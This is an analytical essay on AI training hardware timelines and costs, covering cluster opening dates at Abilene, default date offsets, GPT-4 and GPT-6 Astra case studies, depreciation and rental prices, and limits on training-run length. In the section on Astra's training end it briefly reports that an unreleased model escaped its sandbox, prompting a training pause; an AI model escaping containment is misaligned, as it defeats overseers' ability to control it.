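Pilz and colleagues usually take a cluster's first operational date to be the date someone first reported that it existed. They expect most of these dates to be a few weeks to a few months late, since an owner may run a cluster for some time before announcing it. Some owners instead announce a cluster before anyone can use it.

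Regulatory filings can also give the wrong date, and so can satellite images, which show roofs and cooling equipment but not chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the campus's eight buildings separately. A filing had Building 4 due by late March 2026, and it looked finished in a satellite image from 24 March. But there were fewer cars outside than at the first two buildings, and on 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 megawatts were operational, which is what Buildings 1 and 2 use on their own. Epoch AI settled on 23 May for Building 4. If that is right, the filing and the image would both have given a date about two months too early.

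Opening dates taken from earnings calls can be too late. On 10 September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer. Epoch AI uses that date as the opening date for Buildings 5 and 6, although they could have opened at any time in the six weeks since the previous satellite check.

Epoch AI extrapolated the 1 November 2026 date for Buildings 7 and 8 from Building 3's construction. In March, Building 8 looked roughly like Building 3 had in September 2025, so Epoch AI assumed that it would also open seven months later. The seven months are based on Building 3 opening in April, but Epoch AI now puts that opening at 23 May, which would move Building 8's to late November.

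Developers keep most training dates private. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B is an exception, and Cottier and colleagues use it to get a training time of 793.5 hours, or 33 days. For most models, outsiders have to count back from the release. The resulting dates tend to be too late, because developers can hold back a finished model for as long as they like.

Release dates are rarely off by more than a few days. For example, OpenAI gave selected organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying users over the following days.

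### Default offsets

Cottier and colleagues needed hardware and training dates for dozens of models and knew the real ones for only a few. They filled the gaps with two rules:

hardware availability date = GPU's market launch + 90 days

training start date = release date − training time − 60 days

The 90 days cover the time between a GPU going on sale and the maker shipping it to a buyer. Nothing is added to the announcement date for Google's TPUs, because Google doesn't sell these chips and so there is no delivery to wait for. But Google could have used a TPU before announcing it, or announced one before it had many. The 60 days in the second rule allow for evaluating the model and writing the paper. If the training time is unknown, it is replaced by the median of the known values in the dataset, about 33 days.

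The hardware availability date is the earliest day a buyer could have had the chip. This date can be years earlier than the day a particular developer received any. The rules also don't separately allow time for installing the chips and testing the cluster.

To look up the price of rented hardware, the same paper estimates when the developer rented its chips. It subtracts the training time from the release date, then subtracts two months for preparation before the run, which Cottier and colleagues call an educated guess. The paper's other calculation treats almost the same day as the start of training, because it places the two months after the run instead. If developers need two months both before and after training, they procure their chips about four months plus the training time before release.

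The 33-day median is probably too short for recent frontier models. Cottier and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that training times grow by a factor of about 1.2 a year, and at that rate 33 days would become 57 after three years. They designed the offsets for cost estimates, which barely change when a date moves by a few months. Date errors matter much more when measuring lags, because a three-month error in a date changes the lag by three months.

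### GPT-4

GPT-4 is a useful test because its training end date is public. Cottier and colleagues take the date, August 2022, from OpenAI's technical report. Greg Brockman also remembers "August or so" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The start date in the table is the end date minus the leaked training time of 90 to 100 days.

| Event | Date | Months since the A100's launch |
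|---|---|---|
| Nvidia launches the A100 | 14 May 2020 | 0 |
| Buyers could have A100s in hand (90-day default) | 12 August 2020 | 3 |
| GPT-4's training starts (calculated) | About May 2022 | 24 |
| Training ends | August 2022 | 27 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 |

The lag from hardware availability to training start was about 21 months, training took about three, and the lag from training end to release was about seven. (Brockman calls the last one a "six-month delay", which is about right if training ended late in August.)

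OpenAI's cluster could have started working at any point between August 2020 and May 2022, so the 21 months don't measure how long its chips sat unused. If the cluster opened early in 2022, the chips were new to OpenAI even though the design was almost two years old. We can't tell from these dates alone whether the installation was slow or the purchase was late.

Brockman explains part of the delay after training. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 with the weaker GPT-3.5, partly to test its systems for serving users before GPT-4 arrived. A comparison of labs by their released models that December would have missed GPT-4, a much stronger model that OpenAI had finished at least three months earlier.

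The default offsets of 60 days from the end of training to release and 33 days for the median training time put the start of training here in mid-December 2022, about seven months after it really began. Using the leaked training time instead of the median gives October 2022, still about five months late. Cottier and colleagues avoided most of this error by using the known end date, but they would have had no way of noticing it for a developer that never publishes one.

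### GPT-6 Astra

Astra's hardware is better documented than GPT-4's, but its training dates are much less certain. In *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (22 July 2025), OpenAI wrote that Oracle had begun delivering GB200 racks (cabinets of connected servers) to Abilene in June. OpenAI also wrote that parts of the site were running and that it had recently started early training and inference there.

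| Event | Date | Months since first delivery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle delivers the first GB200 racks | June 2025 | 0 | OpenAI |
| Early training and inference | By 22 July 2025 | 1 | OpenAI |
| Building 1 full, about 50,000 GPUs | About 26 September 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI, from images and announcements |
| Building 2 full, about 100,000 GPUs in total | About 24 December 2025 | 6 | Epoch AI, from a permit and images |
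| Training starts | About January 2026 | 7 | Unofficial |
| Pretraining ends | About July 2026 | 13 | Unofficial |
| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September 2026 | 15 | OpenAI |

OpenAI said Astra's training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs, took place at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer misreported Jensen Huang's figure as 100,000 "server racks". The Grace Blackwell systems used for the run have 72 GPUs per rack, so that would be 7.2 million GPUs, far more than the site could hold. The same article mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later work, which matches the size of the finished Abilene campus, at about 50,000 GPUs in each of eight buildings.

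LifeArchitect.ai's *GPT 6* gives the two unofficial dates without sources. January 2026 is plausible, because Abilene could not have run 100,000 GPUs much before the end of December. But the page's compiler may have worked the date out from the same building records, in which case the agreement doesn't support it. OpenAI's statement would also be true if the run had started in Building 1 in the autumn and passed 100,000 GPUs later. Since the first two buildings together hold only about 100,000 GPUs, the run either used nearly all of both or spread into Buildings 3 and 4 once they opened in May.

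OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so its training start date should be the start of its own run, not an earlier model's.

The end of training is harder to date, because reinforcement learning may have continued into August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused some of that work during the summer after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. LifeArchitect.ai dates the pause from 14 to 28 August. However, Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, writes that by the time of the announcement on 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models for deployment and had already resumed part of it. A full two-week pause would then have started in early August.

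Neither account makes clear whether the pause affected Astra. Liu reports that OpenAI already suspected Astra of reaching its highest risk level for cyberattacks, so the model must have been far enough along to test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a new model was still coming soon and that the delay would affect later releases. The time from the end of training to release was therefore between a few days and two months, compared with about seven months for GPT-4.

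The default offsets give 2 June 2026 as Astra's training start, five months after the unofficial date. The rule gives late dates for both GPT-4 and Astra, mainly because frontier runs last much longer than 33 days or the developer waits much longer than 60 days to release. Both reasons apply to GPT-4, but probably only the first applies to Astra.

Nvidia announced the GB200 in March 2024. Astra appeared about 30 months later, close to GPT-4's 34 months. But Oracle didn't deliver the first racks to OpenAI's Abilene site until 15 months after the announcement. An analyst who added the 90-day offset to the announcement date instead of the market launch date would have estimated that buyers received GB200s in June 2024, a year before any reached Abilene.

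### How long chips wait between delivery and use

Abilene also gives a rough measure of how long chips sit idle after delivery. Oracle delivered the first racks in June 2025, and OpenAI was using some of them by 22 July, so the first chips waited about seven weeks at most and perhaps only a few days.

Filling a whole building took longer. Epoch AI considers three months enough time to install 50,000 GPUs and estimates that Building 1 was completed in late September. If the racks arrived at a steady pace, the average one had been on site for about six weeks by then. Some racks were already working before the building was full, but Epoch AI's timeline shows no capacity at the campus until that point, so it understates what OpenAI could use in August.

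Pilz and colleagues make a similar assumption for the industry as a whole. When they compared their dataset with Nvidia's production, they left out H100s made in 2025 because these were unlikely to be in any working system by 1 March. This implies that a chip made on 1 January would take at least two months to enter use. They did not measure this delay, but it fits what happened at Abilene.

Power can make the wait longer. The first two buildings could use a 200-megawatt substation that had been on the site since 2022 and was large enough for both after an expansion in 2024. The other six needed a 1-gigawatt substation, which was unfinished in September 2025 and close to completion in mid-January 2026. By then Building 3 seemed to have all its power and cooling equipment, yet Epoch AI puts its opening four months later.

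It isn't clear that any chips were idle during those four months. Construction was still going on around the building, and Oracle may have timed its deliveries to match. The delay could have come from the grid connection, the interior work or the supply of chips, and overhead images can't distinguish between these causes.

For a well-prepared site, then, one to three months is a reasonable allowance between delivery and use, but applying it everywhere would be risky. Abilene was OpenAI's flagship project, and power was ready for its first phase. Chips that arrive before a site has power could sit in storage much longer, and shipment estimates would still count them.

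### Why one acquisition date can mislead

Large clusters grow in stages, so they don't have a single start date. OpenAI wrote on 22 July 2025 that parts of Abilene were running. Fortune reported on 23 September that Oracle considered the campus "already up and running", and Crusoe, the company developing the site, announced on 30 September that the first phase was live. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings opened in November 2026. Any of these dates could be used as the first operational date, and the earliest and latest are more than 15 months apart.

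The average opening date of the eight equally large buildings is mid-June 2026, a year after the first racks arrived. An analyst who assigned the finished campus of about a million H100-equivalents to July 2025 would misdate nearly all of it. Six of the eight buildings also opened after Astra's likely training start, so their dates are little help in estimating when OpenAI got the chips to begin that run. Pilz and colleagues reduce this problem by giving some expansions their own entries and dropping the older entry from their totals once the newer system is working.

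When a lab rents chips, the date it gets access can differ from the date the owner acquired them. Oracle, for example, owns the chips at Abilene that OpenAI uses. If a cloud company has already rented its chips to other customers, the gap can be years. OpenAI also rents from many suppliers, so no single date could describe when it acquired all its capacity. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* lists Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, CoreWeave and Oracle among the company's partners, along with several chip designers.

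One training run can also use several campuses, as those for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 reportedly did, but Pilz and colleagues do not record which clusters were used together. If a lab combined a campus from 2023 with one from 2025, the fair date for the run's hardware would depend on how many chips came from each, and developers rarely publish those numbers. Even matching a model to one cluster is often guesswork, since Pilz and colleagues found a likely cluster for about half of the largest training runs they checked, and official confirmation for only a third.

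Conversely, several models can share the same chips. OpenAI reports in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it also trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems at Abilene. GPT-5.5 and Astra both trained at this site, where the first racks arrived in June 2025, but GPT-5.5 came out first, so its lag from first delivery to release is shorter. The difference reflects the order in which OpenAI used the site, not how quickly Oracle installed the hardware. More models may follow from the same work, since OpenAI applies its training data summary to Astra and to all later releases in the model's lifecycle. If those releases build on Astra's pretraining, they will share its training start date, and their lags will grow with each new version.

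## How the purchase date changes the estimated cost of a run

A cluster outlasts any single training run, so the cost of a run depends on how much of the hardware's price is assigned to it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million, but the final run cost only $40 million. The $800 million is the acquisition cost, the full price of the chips, servers and networking. The $40 million is mostly amortised cost, meaning the value the hardware lost during the run, plus a few million dollars for electricity.

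Acquisition cost is the money an organisation must commit before it can begin a run of this size on its own hardware, so it indicates how few could attempt one. To compare spending with a model's revenue, amortised cost is the better figure because it counts only what that model used up. A company with $40 million could not have bought the cluster, but revenue from GPT-4 did not have to cover the full $800 million, because the chips could be reused for other work. OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft, so neither figure is what it paid.

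### From the price of a chip to the cost of a run

The calculation starts with the earliest known price of one GPU, which for the A100 was $15,000 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, a factor they get by comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-GPU server with the price of eight separate GPUs. They multiply again by 1.23 to add the network between servers, which they take to be 19% of a cluster's total cost. Each A100 therefore cost about $30,630 to acquire and connect.

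Hardware then loses value, mainly because newer chips do more work per dollar. Cottier and colleagues assume that it loses value as fast as the performance per dollar of GPUs improves, which is 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so each year multiplies the value by 10^(−0.14), or about 0.72:

value at training start = acquisition cost × 10^(−0.14 × years since availability)

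| Years since the chip became available | Value left | Hardware cost of a 100-day run, per $1,000 of acquisition cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $88 |
| 1 | 72% | $64 |
| 2 | 52% | $46 |
| 3 | 38% | $34 |

The last column also requires the loss during the run itself. A value that shrinks in this way is always falling at a rate of 0.14 × ln 10, or about 32% of its current level per year. (The natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, converts powers of ten into a continuous rate.) Over a whole year the loss comes to 28%, not 32%, because the value being reduced gets smaller along the way. Training runs are usually short enough to ignore this difference, which gives:

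hardware cost of the run ≈ value at training start × years of training × 0.14 × ln 10

Cottier and colleagues apply the formula to chip-hours instead of a whole cluster, because they can estimate chip-hours for more models.

### Reproducing the GPT-4 estimate

GPT-4's figures can be reproduced from public inputs, though the two most important ones are second-hand.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
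|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25,000 A100s | Second-hand, from a leak |
| Length of the run | 95 days, the middle of a 90 to 100 day range | Second-hand, from the same leak |
| End of training | August 2022 | OpenAI |
| Time from availability to training start | 1.75 years | Calculated, using the leaked duration and the default 90 days for shipping |
| Acquisition cost per chip | $30,630 | Reported A100 price and estimated server and network costs |

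The leaked figures come from *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), a SemiAnalysis report based on unnamed sources. With these inputs, the cluster cost 25,000 × $30,630 = $766 million, close to the published $800 million. After 1.75 years it was worth 57% of that, or $436 million. At a depreciation rate of 0.322 per year, the 95-day run then used up $436 million × 95/365 × 0.322, or about $37 million.

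Electricity adds about $3 million, which brings the total to about $40 million. The electricity estimate assumes that each GPU and its share of the server can draw up to 0.8 kilowatts and average 75% of that, that cooling and power distribution add 10%, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A later report from SemiAnalysis gives about 20,000 A100s for the same 90 to 100 days. That would reduce the acquisition cost to about $613 million and the cost of the run to about $32 million. Both versions of the leak give the same training compute, 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the smaller cluster would have needed a utilisation of 42% instead of 34%. Either utilisation is believable for OpenAI, so the compute figure doesn't help to choose between the two cluster sizes.

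Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval for acquisition costs of half to twice the estimate if the developer used GPUs. The interval for the cost of a run is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. It is wider because the cost of a run also depends on chip-hours and the rate of depreciation.

### Renting the same chips

A simpler method multiplies the chip-hours by a cloud company's hourly price. Cottier and colleagues collected 90 rental prices from 2015 to 2023. For each model, they picked the developer's most likely cloud provider, such as Microsoft for OpenAI, and used the price nearest to the estimated procurement date. They used the price for a three-year commitment by default, which was closest on average to the quotes they had requested from cloud companies. Those quotes showed that large customers can pay much less than the list price.

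The 2024 AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, used this method and estimated that training GPT-4 cost over $78 million, according to Voronoi. That is about $1.37 per chip-hour for 57 million chip-hours, compared with about 70 cents for depreciation and electricity. Across all the models, cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on depreciation and electricity.

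Much of the gap comes from expenses that the amortised figure leaves out. A cloud company's price covers buildings, maintenance, staff, interest and idle chips, plus a profit. Public prices are also higher than the private rates that big AI developers negotiate. The gap is widest for Google. AltIndex's *AI Model Training Cost Have Skyrocketed by more than 4,300% Since 2020* lists Gemini Ultra at $30 million by the amortised method and $191 million by the rental method. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each TPU costs Google about $5,000 to produce, while the rental method uses the price Google charges outside customers.

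The two methods' estimates of growth are much closer than their estimates of cost. The cost of training frontier models rose 2.4 times a year by the amortised method (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5 times by the rental method (2.1 to 3.1). Both methods multiply the same chip-hours by an hourly cost, so if one hourly cost is always about twice the other, the two totals grow at the same rate. Leaving out models trained on TPUs has a larger effect than the choice of method, raising the amortised growth rate to about 3 times a year.

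Growth in the cost of the most expensive runs may have slowed since then. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the most expensive run to date, and finds that its amortised cost rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, roughly doubling each year. This rate covers only the single most expensive run at each date, not the ten largest models.

Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two actual costs. BLOOM's final run used 37% of the energy of a project with a €3 million grant, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. This is closer to the amortised estimate of $0.8 million than to the rental estimate of $2 million. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B gives a rate of $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million for the run, which is much closer to the rental estimate of $1.5 million than to the amortised estimate of $0.7 million. The amortised estimate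 was too low both times, as one would expect from a method that omits so many of the owner's expenses.

### When the dates are wrong

The amortisation formula depreciates a chip from the date the hardware became available, not the date it was bought, so an A100 bought in 2020 and one bought in 2022 have the same value on any given day. This would make sense if the price of new A100s had fallen at the formula's rate of 28% a year, but it fell far more slowly. Cottier and colleagues list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, but under their formula the chip is worth only $8,500 by May 2022.

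Buying chips later makes the cluster cheaper but raises the estimated hardware cost of the run. If Microsoft had bought all of GPT-4's chips just before the run, at the 2022 price, the cluster would have cost $638 million, 17% less than at the 2020 price. But the chips would not have lost any value before training started, so the hardware cost of the run would have been $54 million instead of $37 million.

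Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), could underestimate costs when labs bought hardware well before publication. Its main method priced hardware using the average performance per dollar on the day a model was published, but developers may buy hardware months or years before training starts, a limitation noted in the study. Performance per dollar was doubling every 2.5 years, so if a lab bought its chips two years before publication, this method would put the cost at 57% of the true figure. The study's estimates based on the prices of the GPUs developers had actually used were about twice as high on average. The age of the chips may explain part of that difference.

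Cottier and colleagues tested how much their default dates affect estimated costs. They lengthened the lag between hardware availability and training by removing the 90 days for shipping and moving the start of training 15 days later, which lowered costs by 4% on average. They shortened the lag by allowing 180 days for shipping and moving the start 60 days earlier, which raised costs by 10%. Neither change affected the growth rate.

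These effects are small because the changes add up to at most 105 days in one direction and 150 in the other, which under the formula would lower the hardware cost of a run by 9% or raise it by 14%. The average effects are smaller still, probably because the shipping allowance doesn't apply to TPUs, the training dates of some models are known, and electricity costs the same however old the chips are. The growth rate doesn't change because moving every model's dates by the same amount multiplies all the costs by about the same factor.

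The growth rate would change only if lags became longer or shorter over the years, and then only slightly. If the typical lag had lengthened by a year between 2016 and 2023 and the estimate had not accounted for it, the true growth rate would be about 2.3 times a year instead of 2.4.

The test is much weaker evidence about any single lab. If a lab trains on chips that are three years older than an analyst assumes, an estimated hardware cost of $100 million should be $38 million. Cottier and colleagues never moved a date by close to three years, and even if they had, correcting one model out of 41 by 62% would change their average by only 1.5%. The test supports using default dates for a trend across many models, but a comparison of two labs' costs needs the real age of each lab's hardware.

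### Is 0.14 still a good rate?

The rate of 0.14 is based on GPU performance with 32-bit numbers, and Cottier and colleagues note that counting the gains from newer number formats would raise it. More recent data still gives a similar rate. Epoch AI calculates that the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold each quarter rose by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation, or 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, with a 90% interval of about 0.13 to 0.22.

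Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If old chips lose value because better ones arrive, an H100 should have kept most of its value for almost two years and then lost it quickly.

Resale prices provide a more direct test of the assumption. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded the prices of used GPUs while building a 128-GPU cluster entirely from second-hand parts. The table below converts these prices into annual rates and adds Epoch AI's data on the price of new H100s.

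| Chip | Period | Change in price | Average fall, orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (16 GB), launch to resale | May 2018 to March 2026 | $10,000 to $60 | 0.28 |
| A100 (40 GB), launch to resale | May 2020 to March 2026 | $12,000 to $1,900 | 0.14 |
| H100, launch to resale | September 2022 to March 2026 | About $34,000 to $18,500 | 0.08 |
| H100, new | 2023 to 2025 | $30,000 to $26,000 | 0.03 |

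On average, the A100 lost value at almost exactly the assumed rate, but the decline was not steady. Cao and colleagues fit a curve on which the A100 still has 73% of its launch price after four years and then falls to about 16% in less than two more. They conclude that GPUs lose value faster as they age. On this curve, GPT-4's run would have used up only about $7 million of hardware value, because it took place early in the A100's life. That figure is poorly supported, since they have no resale prices from a chip's first three or four years, when few data centres are selling.

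V100 prices also depend heavily on the type of sale. Cao and colleagues bought V100s in bulk for $215 each in May 2024, when their fitted curve gives about $715. The $60 in the table is also a bulk price, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from comparing bulk purchases with single listings.

Shortages can push chip prices up. According to IntuitionLabs, used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 in mid-2024, well above their launch price. The formula would give a chip that gained value during a run a negative amortised cost, even though its owner gave up months of rent by using it for training.

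### Rents since 2025

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines depreciation as economists often do, as the fall in an asset's rental value as it ages. By late 2025, H100 rents suggested that a depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year was too low. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, reports that rents fell from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 on 17 December 2025. Even if rents peaked at the chip's launch, they fell by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year.

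Kshirsagar argues that the second-hand market is too small to absorb the chips that large buyers discard, and that limited electricity makes the problem worse. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, an old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn several times as much, so at some point the old chip isn't worth running at any price.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. This 38% rise, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, cancelled a full year of the assumed depreciation in five months. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and openly available models, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive and delayed some clusters.

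Rents stayed high for the rest of the year, though they varied between sources. On 7 September, the trading platform Ornn put the H100 rent at $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month earlier (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). H100 rents were rising again in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

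The shortage has not raised prices for every old chip. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) finds that the median advertised price for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 between October 2024 and November 2026, while the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. That fall is about 0.11 orders of magnitude a year, not far from the assumed rate, although the mix of chips on offer also changed. Kshirsagar's argument about power may therefore hold for chips as old as the V100 but not yet for the H100.

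Physical wear explains little of this. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. These low rates support Cottier and colleagues' decision to ignore breakdowns. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100s on contracts that run into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

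Investors are also debating how quickly chips lose value. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry expects big technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 by assuming that their chips last too long. Many of these companies spread the cost of their chips evenly over five or six years. After three years, a six-year schedule leaves 50% of the original value, while the 0.14 rate used by Cottier and colleagues leaves 38%, so they assume a faster early decline than these companies do. In early 2026, used H100s were priced at $18,500, about 54% of their launch price after three and a half years, which is higher than either method would give.

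The exact rate doesn't matter much for GPT-4. At a faster rate, the chips are worth less when training starts but lose a larger share of that value during the run, and the two effects partly cancel out. The hardware cost is $37 million at a rate of 0.14, and would be $27 million at the H100's resale rate of 0.08 and $42 million at the V100's 0.28. Across all the models they studied, Cottier and colleagues found that a rate of 0.10 lowered costs by 15% on average and a rate of 0.18 raised them by 10%, again with no significant effect on growth.

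The rate is a much worse guide to runs on H100s since late 2025. If a new H100 cost $30,000, the formula gives a hardware cost of about 89 cents per chip-hour in October 2025 and 78 cents in March 2026. Rents rose over the same period, from about twice the formula's figure to three times. The two methods gave similar growth rates up to 2023 because the ratio of rents to the formula's figure was fairly stable, but they could now give quite different ones.

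Dates also matter more to the rental method than they did in 2024, when Cottier and colleagues could match prices loosely because rents hardly changed. Running 100,000 H100s for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours, which would cost $408 million at the October 2025 contract price and $564 million at the March 2026 price. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier. Two labs could therefore train on the same chips in the same month and pay very different amounts, depending on when each signed its contract.

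## How soon new chips are used in the largest training runs

A developer with the money for a training run can start now on current chips, or wait for better ones and train for less time. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple mathematical model of this choice to derive an upper limit on how long a run should last. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later on newer hardware.

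### Start now or wait

Suppose a lab has a fixed budget and must finish training by a date T. It spends the whole budget on chips at an earlier date S and runs them until the deadline. If the performance per dollar of chips grows smoothly at a rate g, the lab gets:

compute per dollar = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H₀ is the performance per dollar at the outset. Waiting raises the middle term, because later chips are better, and lowers the last one, because less time remains. To find the best starting date, differentiate with respect to S:

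H₀ × e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best run therefore lasts 1/g, whatever the deadline or budget. Sevilla and colleagues use g = 0.281 a year, which corresponds to performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years and gives a run of about 3.6 years, or 43 months. When 43 months remain, waiting another month cuts the lab's training time by 2.3% and raises speed per dollar by 2.3%, so the lab gains nothing. It should wait if it has five years left and should already be training if it has one.

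A run that is a year or so shorter or longer than the best length yields only slightly less compute per dollar. By the same formula, a two-year run yields 87% of the compute per dollar of a 43-month run, and a one-year run yields 58%. A three-month run, about as long as GPT-4's, yields only 18%.

Labs accept the apparent waste of a short run on new chips partly because they can use the chips for other work afterwards. The model counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, so it greatly overstates what a short run costs. GPT-4's run, for example, cost about $40 million on hardware worth $800 million.

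### From 43 months to nine

While a lab waits for better chips, training methods also improve and get more out of each operation, and the lab's budget may grow. In the simplest version of the model, methods and budget each add their own growth rate to g, which shortens the limit.

| What improves while the lab waits | Combined growth rate per year | Longest sensible run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 43 months |
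| Hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 15 months |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| All three, with chips added during the run | No single rate | 10.2 months |

The rate for algorithms, 0.541, comes from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition fell 44-fold in seven years. The rate for budgets, 1.03, is the growth rate of training compute minus the rate of hardware improvement.

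The last row of the table covers the case where a lab buys more chips while the run is under way. If only hardware and budgets are growing, the limit goes back to 43 months, because the lab can spend new money when it arrives and has no reason to delay the start for it. Improvements in algorithms lower the limit again, because a lab more or less fixes its training method at the start, so chips it adds later run an older method. Sevilla and colleagues added this case in May 2026.

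Epoch AI has also updated the growth rates, and now estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar by a factor of about 1.35. The natural logarithms of these factors sum to 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The often-quoted nine-month limit comes from this estimate.

Epoch AI leaves budgets out of this calculation because developers can add new chips during a run. But the case from May 2026 shows that rising budgets still shorten the limit when algorithms are also improving. With the newer growth rates and the old rate for budgets, its formula gives a limit of about 6.6 months. The limit is therefore quite soft, and a developer who trained for ten months would not necessarily be making a mistake.

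Renting makes the model even less reliable. A lab that could rent any number of chips for any length of time should wait until just before its deadline, then rent a very large number of the newest chips for a few days. Sevilla and colleagues expect the model to fail for renters whose runs need only a small part of the available capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, but nobody can rent a hundred thousand of the newest ones for a week. For their largest runs, these labs have to reserve whole buildings long in advance, much like labs that buy their chips.

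The deadline is artificial too, since a lab can usually postpone a release. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many labs start runs at different times, and that in any given quarter the lab whose run was closest to the best length will release the model trained with the most compute. This argument holds as long as the labs have similar budgets. A lab with five times as much money as its rivals can choose a poor length and still train the model with the most compute.

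### Testing the model on past runs

In 2023 a student in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI researchers tested the model against past training runs. Only 95 of the 746 runs in the combined dataset had the necessary information, mainly because most developers had not reported how long they trained. The longest run, in 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, which was 5.4 months at the growth rates of the time.

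The model was much worse at describing how developers make decisions. If they were weighing better chips against lost time, they should have been training on new chips, but the average run used a GPU released 2.5 years earlier. At the model's rate of improvement, those developers got about half the performance per dollar of the best chips available. Runs above 10²⁰ FLOP used hardware that was three years old on average. The trade-off also suggests that developers with better chips would train for less time than others in the same year, but they didn't. Several open-source developers said they didn't plan around future chips because hardware improves in jumps that are hard to predict.

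These results are good evidence that the model doesn't describe what developers do. They are consistent with the upper limit, because a developer who also cares about releasing early will choose a run shorter than the limit, but they don't support it much, since almost any model with a limit of more than six months would fit them too.

The test is also weaker evidence about today's frontier labs than about the field as a whole. A run of 10²⁰ FLOP is about 200,000 times smaller than GPT-4's, so even the "large" runs in the sample were mostly modest. The test also counted a GPU's age from its release, which doesn't show how long the developer had owned it.

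GPT-4 is an example of why old chips can be the right choice. When OpenAI started training in about May 2022, the A100 was two years old and Nvidia had already announced the H100. Under the 90-day rule for shipping, a buyer could have received H100s around 20 December 2022. H100s are about three times as fast as A100s, so the same number would have finished the run in roughly a month, in late January 2023. OpenAI finished on A100s in August 2022, about five months sooner.

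Waiting for the H100 would also have saved OpenAI little money. An H100 cost about $34,000, 2.7 times as much as an A100 did in 2022, and its peak 16-bit speed was 3.2 times as high, so OpenAI would have got only about a sixth more computation per dollar.

New data-centre chips arrive every one to two years, so a lab planning a three-month run usually has no better chip to wait for. The smooth curve in the model doesn't show this. The lab has to choose between starting now and waiting only in the few months before a new generation ships, and even then the first deliveries may be too small for a frontier run.

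### How long the largest runs last

Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 language models released after 2020 that were each among the five largest by training compute when they came out. If that continues, the largest runs will reach the limit of 8.6 months around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

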